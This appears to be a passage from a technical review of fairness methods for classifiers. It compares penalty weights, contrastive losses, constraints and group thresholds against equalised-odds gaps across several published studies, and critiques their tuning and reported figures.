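The accuracy search covers 640 settings across the two datasets. Chi and colleagues report running each experiment with five seeds. If that includes the search, the search took 3,200 training runs and the λ sweeps took at most another 90. Combining every λ with every other setting would have taken 13,440 runs, so tuning in stages avoided about three quarters of them.

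Batch size and temperature partly determine the effect of λ, but Chi and colleagues chose both without considering the equalised-odds gap. The batch size that gives the best F1 could be one at which a λ of 5 has little effect.

In the sweeps, the equalised-odds gap generally shrank as λ rose, and F1 fell. Over the same range of λ, the gap changed more in two-stage training than in one-stage training, with comparable or better F1. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy updates the encoder throughout one-stage training and favours any feature that predicts the label, including features that reveal the group. In two-stage training, only the contrastive terms train the encoder.

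Both methods still include SupCon at λ = 0, so the sweeps show what CS-InfoNCE adds to SupCon, not what the whole method adds to cross-entropy.

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of λ depends on temperature, batch size and text alteration. Using two-stage training, they varied each setting around its default and compared λ = 0 with λ = 5 on the biographies and with λ = 2 on Jigsaw. On the biographies, the larger weight consistently reduced the gap while F1 stayed relatively high, and they describe the Jigsaw results as similarly stable. This is good evidence that raising λ helps under many settings. But they compared only two values of λ on each dataset, so their results don't establish whether the λ needed to reach a particular gap changes with batch size, as the arithmetic above suggests.

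Objectives with more terms are harder to tune. *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes, 2024) classifies people linked in a network, using an objective that combines cross-entropy, SupCon and three other terms and has five weights. Trying four values of each weight would mean testing 1,024 settings, not counting different temperatures or seeds.

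### A sweep that measures noise

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a range of λ values on a much larger model in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*. They adapted Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with about 8 billion parameters that takes images and text, to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Their penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest soft accuracy among three ethnic categories, where soft accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the true label. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equalised odds, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups while missing more disease in one and raising more false alarms in the other.

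| λ | Accuracy | Accuracy gap on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.50% | 3.80 points |
| 0.1 | 53.75% | 2.10 points |
| 0.5 | 53.55% | 6.04 points |
| 1.0 | 53.35% | 2.01 points |

Gu and colleagues conclude that a moderate weight over-corrects in favour of Hispanic patients, and they recommend λ = 1.0. Their test set is too small to support this. The published percentages fit a test set with 76 Hispanic patients and 108 patients of unknown ethnicity. At λ = 0, the model correctly diagnosed 43 of the Hispanic patients and 57 of the patients of unknown ethnicity. At λ = 0.5, it correctly diagnosed 44 and 56, so a difference of one patient in each group widened the accuracy gap from 3.80 to 6.04 percentage points.

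Training also gave the penalty few comparisons between ethnic categories. Gu and colleagues trained with batches of two, and 90% of the patients are non-Hispanic, so about 82% of random batches contain a single ethnic category and allow no comparison. The remaining batches compare one patient with one other. Each setting had one training run, and the model was only slightly more accurate than chance.

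### Picking the smallest weight that meets a limit

Another approach is to set a limit on the gap and keep the smallest λ that meets it, on the reasoning that a smaller weight distorts the predictions less. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) use this rule for the penalty baselines in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*. In one experiment, they predicted the wages of 1,200 employees and required the average error for each of ten overlapping groups, such as managers or people under 50, to be almost exactly zero.

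| λ | Limits met, out of ten | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0827 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0924 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.0938 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0933 |

The rule selects λ = 100. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 increased the error by 12%, which is most of the increase at λ = 100, without meeting any additional limits.

The rule can also select a useless model. Troxell and colleagues trained five kinds of image network to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, and required the groups' average logits to differ by at most 0.001. Every penalised network that met the limit had an accuracy of about 50%, while their own method reached 81% to 92%. When they raised the limit to 0.01, two of the five penalised networks reached 65% and 71%, and the other three stayed near 50%.

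These limits are far tighter than most developers would need, and they concern average scores regardless of the label, as demographic parity does. A milder limit on the equalised-odds gap might well leave a usable classifier. But Troxell and colleagues found the same instability when predicting defaults on 2,102 small-business loans. Small increases in λ often led the model to give every application the same prediction, whether the penalty was squared or absolute, and a weight's effect on validation data poorly predicted its effect on test data. They gave up tuning the penalty for this dataset.

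### Raising the weight during training

The weight can change during training. In FairHICON, Ko and colleagues increase the weight of the second level linearly from zero at pass 500 to its target at pass 1,000. This lets the encoder separate disease from health before it has to separate the sexes, and they report that the delay stabilises training over a wide range of other settings.

With a schedule, the effective weight depends on when training stops. Ko and colleagues save the version of the model whose validation vectors form the tightest and best-separated clusters. If that version was saved at pass 750, the weight had reached only half its target. Their criterion includes neither accuracy nor the gap, so it may not select the fairest model.

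### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Some good compromises do not minimise the weighted sum for any λ, and finer grids or better schedules cannot fix this.

Suppose 20% of comments are toxic and training could produce any of three classifiers. Classifier A is accurate but has a large gap. Classifier B is less accurate than A but has a smaller gap. Classifier C gives every comment the same score of 0.2, so it has no gap but is useless.

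| Classifier | Cross-entropy | Gap | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.67 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B has a lower total than A only when λ is above 0.8, and a lower total than C only when λ is below 0.53. No λ satisfies both conditions, so B never has the lowest total. A has the lowest total when λ is below about 0.67, and C does when λ is above that. But no other classifier in the table is better than B on both measures, and B is the one to choose if the gap must not exceed 0.2 and the classifier must still be useful.

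The frontier, the set of classifiers that nothing else beats on both measures, is non-convex here because B lies above the straight line between A and C. If B's cross-entropy were 0.38, B would have the lowest total for any λ between 0.53 and 0.8. A system could also choose between A and C at random for each comment. With equal probabilities, this would give an average cross-entropy of 0.40 and a gap of 0.15, slightly better than B, but a comment's classification could then depend on chance.

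Du and colleagues saw a jump of this kind with their equalised-odds penalty on Jigsaw. They compared a weighted sum with their own method at six settings, ranging from most favourable to accuracy to most favourable to fairness. Each entry gives accuracy, then the gap, in percentage points.

| Setting | Weighted sum | Du and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accuracy) | 74.8 / 7.4 | 73.2 / 7.9 |
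| 2 | 74.4 / 6.7 | 72.5 / 5.3 |
| 3 | 74.4 / 5.9 | 72.1 / 3.5 |
| 4 | 74.2 / 5.1 | 71.4 / 2.8 |
| 5 | 74.1 / 5.1 | 70.8 / 2.6 |
| 6 (fairness) | 50.8 / 0.1 | 69.8 / 2.6 |

With the weighted sum, none of the six weights tested gave a gap below 5.1 points without the model collapsing to near-random guessing. The other method reached some of those smaller gaps but lost two to four points of accuracy. The weighted sum was more accurate at gaps above 5 points, so a team that can accept a gap of 6 points has no reason to use anything more complicated, but a team that needs a gap of 3 points does. Six weights are too few to prove that the frontier is non-convex, because a weight between the last two might have given one of the missing gaps.

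### Multi-objective training

Du and colleagues build on multi-gradient descent, which chooses new weights for the two losses at every step so that the weighted average of their gradients is as short as possible. A small step against this average lowers both losses, unless the average is zero, in which case no direction improves both.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the classification loss has gradient (2, 0) and the fairness loss has gradient (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), and a small step against it lowers the classification loss but leaves the fairness loss unchanged. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0.2, 0.6), with a weight of 0.4 on the classification gradient and 0.6 on the fairness gradient. A small step against that vector lowers both losses at the same rate.

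In Du and colleagues' experiments, multi-gradient descent alone reached the same compromise between the two losses whatever the starting point, so their method steers training towards a chosen ratio of those losses. Like the penalty weight, this ratio has no natural scale, since switching to a gap formula that doubles the fairness loss also doubles the ratio. Du and colleagues warn that the settings for averaging gradients over recent batches can be tedious to tune and may not carry over to other datasets.

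### Hard constraints

With a constraint, the developer sets the limit directly and minimises the classification loss subject to a gap of at most, say, 0.2. Among the three classifiers above, this selects B. Unlike λ, the limit has a meaning outside the training run.

Khatti and colleagues compared penalties with constraints on Adult and on a dataset of law students. Strengthening the penalty did not always reduce unfairness on the law data, and it lowered accuracy more than a constraint did. The constrained models consistently met their fairness thresholds. The comparison is inexact because the penalty acted on the difference between the groups' positive prediction rates, while the constraint acted on their ratio. Neither measure uses the true label, so the experiment does not test equalised odds, though Khatti and colleagues say their approach extends to it.

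A model can meet a fairness constraint and still be useless. On Adult, requiring the smaller share to be at least 80% of the larger gave an accuracy of 81.4%. Adding a second fairness constraint, which Khatti and colleagues call equal impact, reduced accuracy to 75.7%. Predicting a low income for everyone would do as well, because about 76% of people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less.

Troxell and colleagues build the constraint into the network as a final layer that replaces each batch of predictions with the nearest batch that satisfies the limit. In the batch of eight, the positives score 0.9 and 0.7 in group 0 and 0.6 and 0.4 in group 1, a soft gap of 0.3. With a limit of 0.1, the layer would lower both scores in group 0 by 0.1 and raise both in group 1 by 0.1. During training, the layer removes the part of the gradient that would push against the limit, so the rest of the network learns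 to predict well within the limit. In their image experiments, this method was more accurate than training normally and adjusting the predictions afterwards, usually by 2% to 5%.

The guarantee does not extend to equalised odds on new data. To equalise the soft true positive rates, the layer needs each person's group and true label, but the true label is what the classifier has to predict. The layer can therefore enforce a limit on the gap in labelled training batches, but the gap on unlabelled cases still has to be measured. Troxell and colleagues define an equalised-odds version, but their experiments limit only average scores and average errors.

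### A tuning procedure

A developer who uses a weighted penalty can avoid most of these problems by settling the requirements before looking at any results.

1. Fix the gap formula, the largest acceptable gap and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. Also fix a minimum true positive rate and a maximum false positive rate for each group, because the gap alone does not reveal levelling down.

2. Check that the validation data can measure the gap to the precision required. Chi and colleagues' Jigsaw validation set has 4,390 comments. If toxicity and mentions of Black identity are unrelated, about 480 of these are toxic comments that mention Black identity. With true positive rates near 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would be about ±6 points, too wide to check a limit of 5 points. An interval of ±2.5 points would take about 3,000 toxic comments from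 each group.

3. Fix the batch size, the temperature and whether the losses are sums or averages, since a change to any of them changes what λ means. The batch should be large enough to contain several examples from the smallest cell.

4. Train without the penalty, then with weights spaced by a constant factor. For a soft-rate penalty added to averaged cross-entropy, the cell sizes suggest where to start. The penalty overrides cross-entropy on a confident, correct positive from the better-served group at a λ close to that cell's share of the batch. If the share is 15%, the values 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 cover both sides. Where accuracy or the gap jumps between neighbouring weights, add values in between.

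5. Train every setting with several seeds, and choose the smallest λ that meets all the limits on validation data in most of the runs, not only in the best one. Five seeds for six weights and the baseline take 35 runs. If no weight qualifies, try a constraint or a multi-objective method, or collect more data for the worst-served cell.

6. Confirm the choice on test data that played no part in it, since a gap can look smaller on the data used to select λ than it is elsewhere. Report the accuracy and each group's error rates for every λ tried, with the spread over seeds. Readers whose limits differ can then choose another point on the curve, and they can see whether the chosen weight sits next to a collapse.

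## Comparisons of several methods under one protocol

Most of the results so far come from teams testing their own methods, and tuning can change such results greatly, as it did for adversarial training on tweets. Running several methods on the same data with comparable tuning is a fairer test. Few such comparisons exist for equalised odds, and the three on photographs described here come from teams promoting their own methods.

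### A prediction penalty beside contrastive methods

*Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. Qi, Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA to predict whether a person is attractive, has a big nose or has bags under the eyes, with sex or age as the sensitive attribute. They trained some models with cross-entropy, alone or with a penalty on the predictions. They trained others with contrastive losses that need no task labels, then fitted a linear classifier on the learned representation. In SimCLR, the simplest of these contrastive methods, an anchor's only positive is another altered copy of the same photograph.

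Qi and colleagues tried six penalty weights between 0.1 and 1. They tuned every method to stay within 1% of the accuracy of plain cross-entropy before comparing the gaps. The table gives the gap and then the accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

| Task and groups | Cross-entropy | With equalised-odds penalty | SimCLR, no fairness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | 25.6 / 80.2 | 22.2 / 79.7 | 26.6 / 80.1 |
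| Attractive, age | 22.8 / 79.2 | 22.8 / 79.0 | 17.5 / 80.0 |
| Big nose, sex | 22.4 / 82.2 | 19.1 / 82.2 | 18.5 / 82.7 |
| Big nose, age | 21.0 / 81.8 | 19.0 / 81.6 | 12.6 / 82.6 |
| Bags under eyes, sex | 5.7 / 81.5 | 6.7 / 81.2 | 10.1 / 82.1 |
| Bags under eyes, age | 12.5 / 83.1 | 11.0 / 83.0 | 10.0 / 82.1 |

The penalty narrowed the gap in four tasks, left it unchanged in one and widened it in one. On average, it reduced the gap slightly, from 18.3 to 16.8 points, with a small loss of accuracy (0.2 points). SimCLR, which has no fairness objective, had a smaller gap than the penalised model in four tasks.

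Conditioning on the true label made no visible difference either. Qi and colleagues also tested a demographic-parity penalty and one that equalises the groups' losses. These two penalties had average equalised-odds gaps of 16.6 and 16.8 points respectively, and each did better than the equalised-odds penalty in four of the six tasks.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the supervised models trained on only 5% of the training photographs, about 8,000, while the contrastive encoders trained on all of them. Qi and colleagues think this probably explains the weak results of the supervised methods. That is plausible, because a network that makes a hundred passes over 8,000 photographs can memorise nearly all of their labels, which leaves few training errors for the penalty to equalise across groups. The experiment therefore shows that an equalised-odds penalty does little when labelled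 data is scarce, but not how the penalty would compare with contrastive training on equal data.

Qi and colleagues' method, SoFCLR, combines a contrastive loss with adversarial training on the 5% of photographs that have group labels. With sex as the sensitive attribute, its gaps were 14.9 points for attractiveness, 8.6 for big noses and 5.2 for bags under the eyes. All three were smaller than the penalty's, at about the same accuracy. A second fair baseline adds a contrastive loss computed separately within each group. It did as well as the penalty on one of the three tasks, better on another and worse on the third.

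Some of the published numbers may be unreliable. The paper gives no formula for its equalised-odds difference. When SoFCLR predicts big noses with sex as the sensitive attribute, this difference is 8.6 points and the equal-opportunity difference is 18.6. If the equalised-odds difference were the average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, it would be at least 9.3, half the equal-opportunity difference. One adversarial baseline also has the same demographic-parity gap (48.70) and the same divergence between score distributions (0.9551) whether the groups are men and women or young and old. Two different groupings are unlikely to match on both measures, so one row may be a copying error.

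The rule about accuracy is the best feature of the protocol, because judging by the gap alone can make a much less accurate method look better. In a separate test on UTK Face that did not apply this rule, Qi and colleagues compared SoFCLR with an older method based on an autoencoder. The autoencoder had a gap of 4.8 points against SoFCLR's 13.0, but its accuracy was about 24 points lower.

### Group labels for one photograph in twenty

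Park and colleagues ran FSCL+ on the same network and task, predicting attractiveness with sex as the group attribute, and used group labels for 5% of the photographs. This allows a rough comparison between the penalty and a supervised contrastive loss when both have equally few group labels.

| Method | Other data it used | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 25.6 | 80.2 |
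| Cross-entropy with equalised-odds penalty | none | 22.2 | 79.7 |
| FSCL+, with SupCon for the rest | task labels for all photographs | 23.4 | 80.6 |
| FSCL+, with guessed group labels | task labels for all photographs | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| SoFCLR | the other photographs, without group labels | 14.9 | 80.0 |

The penalty's gap falls between those of the two versions of FSCL+, although the penalty had a twentieth of the task labels. Differences of a few points mean little because the two teams may have measured the gap differently. Still, FSCL+ has a large advantage with complete labels, where its gap is 6.5, and most of that advantage disappears without them.

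The results also depend a lot on who runs a method. Park and colleagues added adversarial training to SimCLR as a baseline on this task, using group labels for every photograph, and got a gap of 21.9 points and an accuracy of 72.3%. Qi and colleagues also combined adversarial training with contrastive learning, but used a different contrastive loss and far fewer group labels, and got a gap of 14.9 points and an accuracy of 80.0%.

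### FSCL on vision transformers

Two papers from 2026 rerun FSCL on a vision transformer, a larger kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *FairNVT* compares it with four other fairness methods on ten CelebA tasks and one from UTK Face. It measures the average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, which matches Park and colleagues' formula for two labels and two groups. For each method, it reports three runs of the configuration with the highest validation accuracy. Averaging its results over the eleven tasks gives the following, in percentage points.

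| Method | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 11.8 | 88.8 |
| FSCL | 6.3 | 88.9 |
| FairViT (masks parts of the network's attention) | 6.7 | 91.4 |
| FairVPT (learns extra input vectors) | 6.3 | 90.6 |
| FairNet | 5.3 | 90.3 |
| FairNVT | 4.6 | 91.8 |

FSCL narrowed the gap in all eleven tasks and nearly halved it on average, without lowering average accuracy. This is the best evidence that the method works when other researchers test it. However, it no longer stands out, and it had the lowest accuracy of the five fairness methods.

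FairNVT splits the features into a task branch and a sensitive-attribute branch, adds random noise to the sensitive branch, and penalises demographic disparity in the predictions. Its lead over FSCL comes largely from one task, predicting big noses with sex as the sensitive attribute, where FairNVT's gap was 8.3 and FSCL's was 24.7.

That task also appears in Park and colleagues' paper and in *SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026), which also reran FSCL on a vision transformer. The results do not agree. Each entry gives the gap and then the accuracy.

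| Experiment | Big nose, sex | Big nose, age |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, cross-entropy | 17.6 / 84.0 | 14.7 / 84.5 |
| Park and colleagues, FSCL | 7.0 / 82.1 | 6.4 / 83.8 |
| Park and colleagues, FSCL+ | 4.7 / 82.9 | 4.8 / 84.1 |
| *FairNVT*, no fairness term | 36.8 / 81.6 | 22.0 / 81.2 |
| *FairNVT*, FSCL | 24.7 / 80.4 | 11.5 / 84.7 |
| Majee and Iyer, FSCL | 4.0 / 85.0 | 4.6 / 88.2 |

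When models predict the big-nose attribute with sex as the sensitive attribute, FSCL's gap is six times larger in one 2026 paper than in the other. Even for models trained without a fairness term, the gap differs by 19 points between the papers, which is more than any method in the table reduces it.

In the *FairNVT* results, FSCL mainly narrowed the gap in false positives and left the gap in missed cases almost as wide as before. The true-positive gap fell only from 40.3 points to 35.2, so the false-positive gap must have fallen from 33.3 to 14.2.

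Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the networks. Park and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-18, while *FairNVT* freezes a pretrained transformer and trains small added layers with about 6% as many parameters as the full network. *FairNVT* does not specify whether its FSCL baseline trained the whole transformer or only such layers, or whether it used group normalisation.

### How the two papers tuned FSCL

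*FairNVT* tunes FSCL over the learning rates of both training stages and three temperatures. For its own method, it lists three sizes for the added layers, three depths for the classifier head, two clipping thresholds, three noise levels, and four values for the loss weights. If each of the three loss weights can take any of the four values, that makes 3,456 combinations, compared with three for FSCL, not counting learning rates. This imbalance could matter even if only some of the combinations were tried.

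An ablation suggests that FairNVT's architecture and its tuning account for all of its gain in accuracy and about half of its reduction in the gap. When predicting smiling with sex as the sensitive attribute, the model with no fairness term reached 89.6% accuracy and a gap of 5.2 points. FairNVT reached 93.1% and 3.8 points with its penalty, noise and separation loss all switched off, and 93.1% and 2.5 points with them on. These ablations are single runs.

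Batch size mattered even more. Reducing it from 256 to 128 cut FairNVT's gap on big noses by age from 11.1 points to 3.4 and lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 82.0%. Three of the methods tested on that task with a batch size of 256 had gaps between 11.0 and 11.5, so batch size made more difference than the choice among them. *FairNVT* attributes the smaller gap to the model's weaker performance on the task. Elsewhere the paper reports a gap of 7.7 for a model trained with the best configuration on this task, but its main result is 11.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the true variation between runs must be larger than 0.2.

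Majee and Iyer do not describe a hyperparameter search for FSCL. They trained it with fixed settings, using 100 passes through the data and an initial learning rate of 0.1. They trained their own method for about 20 passes at 0.4.

Majee and Iyer mark one row of their main comparison, FSCL with group normalisation on a ResNet-18, as their own re-implementation. The row covers eight tasks, and all sixteen of its gap and accuracy figures match Park and colleagues' published ones to the last printed digit. An independent rerun would have almost no chance of matching so exactly, because the standard deviations Majee and Iyer report are around 0.5 points. The row is therefore best read as Park and colleagues' published result, not as independent confirmation of it.

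Their transformer results are new. On attractiveness by sex, FSCL on a transformer had a gap of 5.7 and an accuracy of 79.9%, compared with the 6.5 and 79.1% that Park and colleagues reported. Averaged over the eight tasks, the gap and accuracy were 6.1 and 82.7% for FSCL, 6.8 and 84.2% for FairViT, and 5.4 and 84.1% for SHASAM, Majee and Iyer's method. This table contains no transformer trained without a fairness term. A separate table does, but that transformer's accuracy on attractiveness is only 74.0%, well below the 79.6% that Park and colleagues got from a small ResNet with cross-entropy. Compared with a baseline that weak, every fairness method appears to lose no accuracy.

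### Changing the batch or changing the loss

To fill each training batch, SHASAM picks anchors from one label-group cell, then the least similar examples with the same label from the other group, and the most similar examples with a different label from the anchors' own group. Its loss pulls the anchors towards the same-label examples and pushes them away from the different-label ones, as in FSCL. Majee and Iyer also tested each of the two ways of filling a batch with each of three losses, which separates the effect of batch selection from the effect of the loss. Most papers mix the two. Each entry gives the gap and then the accuracy for predicting attractiveness.

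| Loss | Batch | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | random | 30.5 / 80.5 | 21.7 / 80.1 |
| SupCon | selected | 24.6 / 81.5 | 14.3 / 81.0 |
| FSCL | random | 6.5 / 79.1 | 12.4 / 79.1 |
| FSCL | selected | 5.9 / 79.0 | 9.9 / 79.3 |
| SHASAM | random | 5.7 / 80.3 | 9.0 / 79.4 |
| SHASAM | selected | 5.6 / 81.3 | 9.9 / 79.6 |

Selecting the batch cut plain SupCon's gap by 6 to 7 points and raised its accuracy, which fits the earlier calculation that balancing a batch removes SupCon's incentive to encode the group. With sex as the sensitive attribute, changing the loss had a much larger effect, as replacing SupCon with FSCL on the same selected batches cut the gap by another 19 points. With age, the two effects were closer, with the loss alone cutting the gap by 9.3 points and batch selection alone by 7.4.

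The differences between FSCL and SHASAM are much smaller, and they depend on the number of examples of each kind per batch. With 8 instead of 16, SHASAM's gap by sex was 7.0 points, larger than FSCL's. SHASAM trains for fewer passes, but selecting examples at every step offsets some of the time saved.

Majee and Iyer's extra measures show why equal opportunity is a poor substitute for equalised odds in these comparisons. When a transformer trained with SHASAM predicts attractiveness, the true-positive gap between the sexes is only 0.8 points, but the equalised-odds gap is 5.3. If the equalised-odds figure is the average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, as in Park and colleagues' formula, the false-positive gap is almost 10 points, so nearly all the remaining disparity is in how often each sex is wrongly labelled attractive.

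### A simple penalty beside FSCL

The *FairNVT* ablations include a second comparison between a prediction penalty and a contrastive loss, this time with the full training data for both methods. The simplest variant keeps only the frozen transformer, one set of added layers and a soft-rate penalty. The penalty targets demographic parity, which *FairNVT* chose as the more stable option because equalised odds must also condition on the label.

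| Method | Smiling, sex: gap / accuracy | Big nose, age: gap / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 5.2 / 89.6 | 22.0 / 81.2 |
| Demographic-parity penalty only | 1.4 / 91.4 | 9.9 / 80.7 |
| FSCL | 1.8 / 92.9 | 11.5 / 84.7 |
| Complete FairNVT | 2.5 / 93.1 | 11.1 / 83.4 |

The bare penalty has the smallest equalised-odds gap on both tasks, but its lead over FSCL is well within the noise (FSCL's standard deviations are 1.1 and 2.8 points), so the two are best treated as tied on this measure. FSCL is more accurate, by 1.5 points on smiling and 4 on big noses. Accuracy is less informative for big noses, because few people in the data have that label and a model can gain accuracy by rarely predicting it. On balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, the penalty scores 70.1% and FSCL 69.1%.

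A demographic-parity penalty can stand in for an equalised-odds one only up to a point. On smiling by sex, the *FairNVT* team varied its weight in the complete model:

| Penalty weight | Demographic-parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 93.2 |
| 0.01 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 93.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 93.1 |
| 1.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 92.1 |

At a penalty weight of 0.3, both the demographic-parity gap and the equalised-odds gap shrink. At 1.0, the demographic-parity gap keeps falling, but the equalised-odds gap becomes larger than it was with no penalty. This is probably because one sex smiles more often in these photographs, which makes the two conditions conflict. Choosing the weight using only the quantity in the loss would have given the worst equalised-odds gap of the four settings.

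### The missing experiment

No published study appears to combine a prediction penalty and a supervised contrastive loss in one objective and then remove each in turn. The three photograph papers each cover part of this comparison. Qi and colleagues compare the two approaches but never combine them, and their contrastive losses use no task labels. Majee and Iyer vary the contrastive loss and the batch but use no penalty. *FairNVT* combines a penalty with non-contrastive terms that act on the representation.

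Their results hint that the two kinds of term may reduce the gap only when used together. With sex as the sensitive attribute on the smiling task, and with the separate sensitive branch, the gap was 3.8 points with no fairness terms, 4.4 with only the penalty, 4.8 with only the noise and the separation loss, and 2.5 with all three. Each row is a single run and the complete method has a standard deviation of 1.5, so this pattern could easily be chance.

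A small experiment would compare cross-entropy plus SupCon alone, with a penalty, with a fair contrastive loss, and with both, giving each version the same number of tuning runs. Without it, anyone who uses both the penalty and the fair contrastive loss cannot know whether the second term helps enough to justify tuning another weight.

### Thresholds on an ordinary model

The photograph papers also omit the baselines that need the least computation. None of them tests reweighting, which matched the contrastive loss on tweets, or the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group on a model trained in the ordinary way.

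In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) evaluated thousands of models on tabular data about people, with equalised odds as the target. Adjusting the thresholds of the best unconstrained models after training gave trade-offs between accuracy and fairness at least as good as those of every other method they could feasibly evaluate.

Cruz and Hardt blame two mistakes for earlier findings to the contrary. Researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, so a better network could be mistaken for a better fairness method. They also compared methods that had reached different gaps, although a model allowed a larger gap will usually be more accurate. Cruz and Hardt avoid both mistakes by first undoing the effect of any fairness training, using the group thresholds that give each model its highest accuracy. They then impose the same limit on the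 gap for all models.

Both mistakes appear in the photograph papers. FairNVT's architecture was 3.5 points more accurate than the ordinary transformer before any fairness term was added, and Majee and Iyer's ordinary transformer did worse than a ResNet-18. The tables also list each method at whatever gap it reached. For example, when predicting big noses with age as the protected attribute, FairViT is 1.5 points more accurate than FairVPT in the *FairNVT* comparison, but its gap is 5.7 points larger, so these results don't show which method would be more accurate at the same gap.

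The standard objection to group-specific thresholds is that they require knowing each person's group at the moment of decision, a constraint Chi and colleagues build into their setting. A moderation system may be able to tell which group a comment mentions, but a lender may not have an applicant's race on record. A developer could use a second model to guess the group, but its mistakes would put some people under the wrong threshold.

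The reply doesn't justify leaving thresholds out of an experiment, where the group labels are available and the result would show how much accuracy is lost under the restriction. It also doesn't apply to a team that knows the group when the model is in use, as a hospital usually knows a patient's age and sex. Such a team can set thresholds on validation data without retraining anything, and should use a penalty or contrastive loss only if it expects one to do better. However, Cruz and Hardt's evidence comes from tabular data, where ordinary models already use the inputs well. On photographs or text, changing the loss might still improve the underlying scores for the worse-served group, which no threshold can do.

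## Results on unseen data and in deployed systems

A fairness penalty acts on training examples, but the goal is to reduce the gap in error rates between groups of people the model has not seen. That gap can differ widely from the training gap, because a large network can learn to classify every training example correctly, which leaves no gap in training.

### How a penalty switches itself off

When a classifier gets every training label right, a prediction penalty has almost nothing to reduce (see the discussion of class collapse). Suppose a network that has fitted the toxicity data scores toxic comments about group A at 0.99 on average and those about group B at 0.98. The soft gap in true positive rates on the training data is then 0.01, however much worse the network does on new comments about B. The penalty's gradient is also small because the scores are so close to 1, and a larger λ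 only multiplies that small gradient.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tracked this process using MinDiff, a penalty that Google researchers introduced in 2019. MinDiff measures how far apart two groups' score distributions are. For one label, a common version of the distance is

$$D = \operatorname{mean}_{A,A} k(p_i,p_j) + \operatorname{mean}_{B,B} k(p_i,p_j) - 2\operatorname{mean}_{A,B} k(p_i,p_j),$$

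where each mean runs over pairs of scores from the groups shown, and k is a Gaussian kernel like the one in the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. With the kernel width of 0.1 used in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, D is 0.83 for the positives in the earlier batch of eight and 0.49 for the negatives. Equalised odds requires both distances to be small. Veldanda and colleagues penalised only the distance among positives, which corresponds to equal opportunity.

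They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. Of the blond people, 6% are men. The table shows the overall error and the difference between men and women in the share of blond people missed. Both are in percentage points, measured on test photographs and averaged over ten runs.

| Network width | Large enough to fit all training labels | Gap, no penalty | Gap, λ = 1.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, λ = 1.5 |
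|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 9 | no | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 13 | yes | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 64 | yes | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

In the widest network, the penalty raised the error and changed the gap by less than the uncertainty in either figure. Even in the narrowest network, where the penalty worked best, a gap of 37 points remained.

The training curves show that the equalised-odds penalty can act only during the middle of training. At the start, the network guesses at random and so makes similar errors on both groups. A gap in error rates then opens, but it returns to zero on the training photographs after about 20,000 steps, once the wide network has fitted them. A demographic-parity penalty stays active when base rates differ, because even a perfect classifier flags different shares of the two groups.

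### Keeping the training loss above zero

If a perfect fit disables the penalty, one remedy is to prevent that fit. Veldanda and colleagues tried early stopping, weight decay (which discourages large weights) and flooding, which reverses the gradient whenever the classification loss falls below a chosen level. For a fair comparison, they set a separate threshold for each sex, limited the gap between the sexes to 10 points and compared the models' remaining error. Errors are percentages on CelebA.

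| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff and weight decay (0.001) | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff and flooding (level 0.1) | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

At every network width, MinDiff alone did slightly worse than an ordinary model with a separate decision threshold for each group. With early stopping or flooding added to MinDiff, the widest network performed best of all.

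The table has no regularised model without MinDiff, so some of the improvement may come from the regularisers. The penalty probably contributed too. With early stopping in the widest network, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%. Without early stopping, the error rose from 5.88% to 6.07%.

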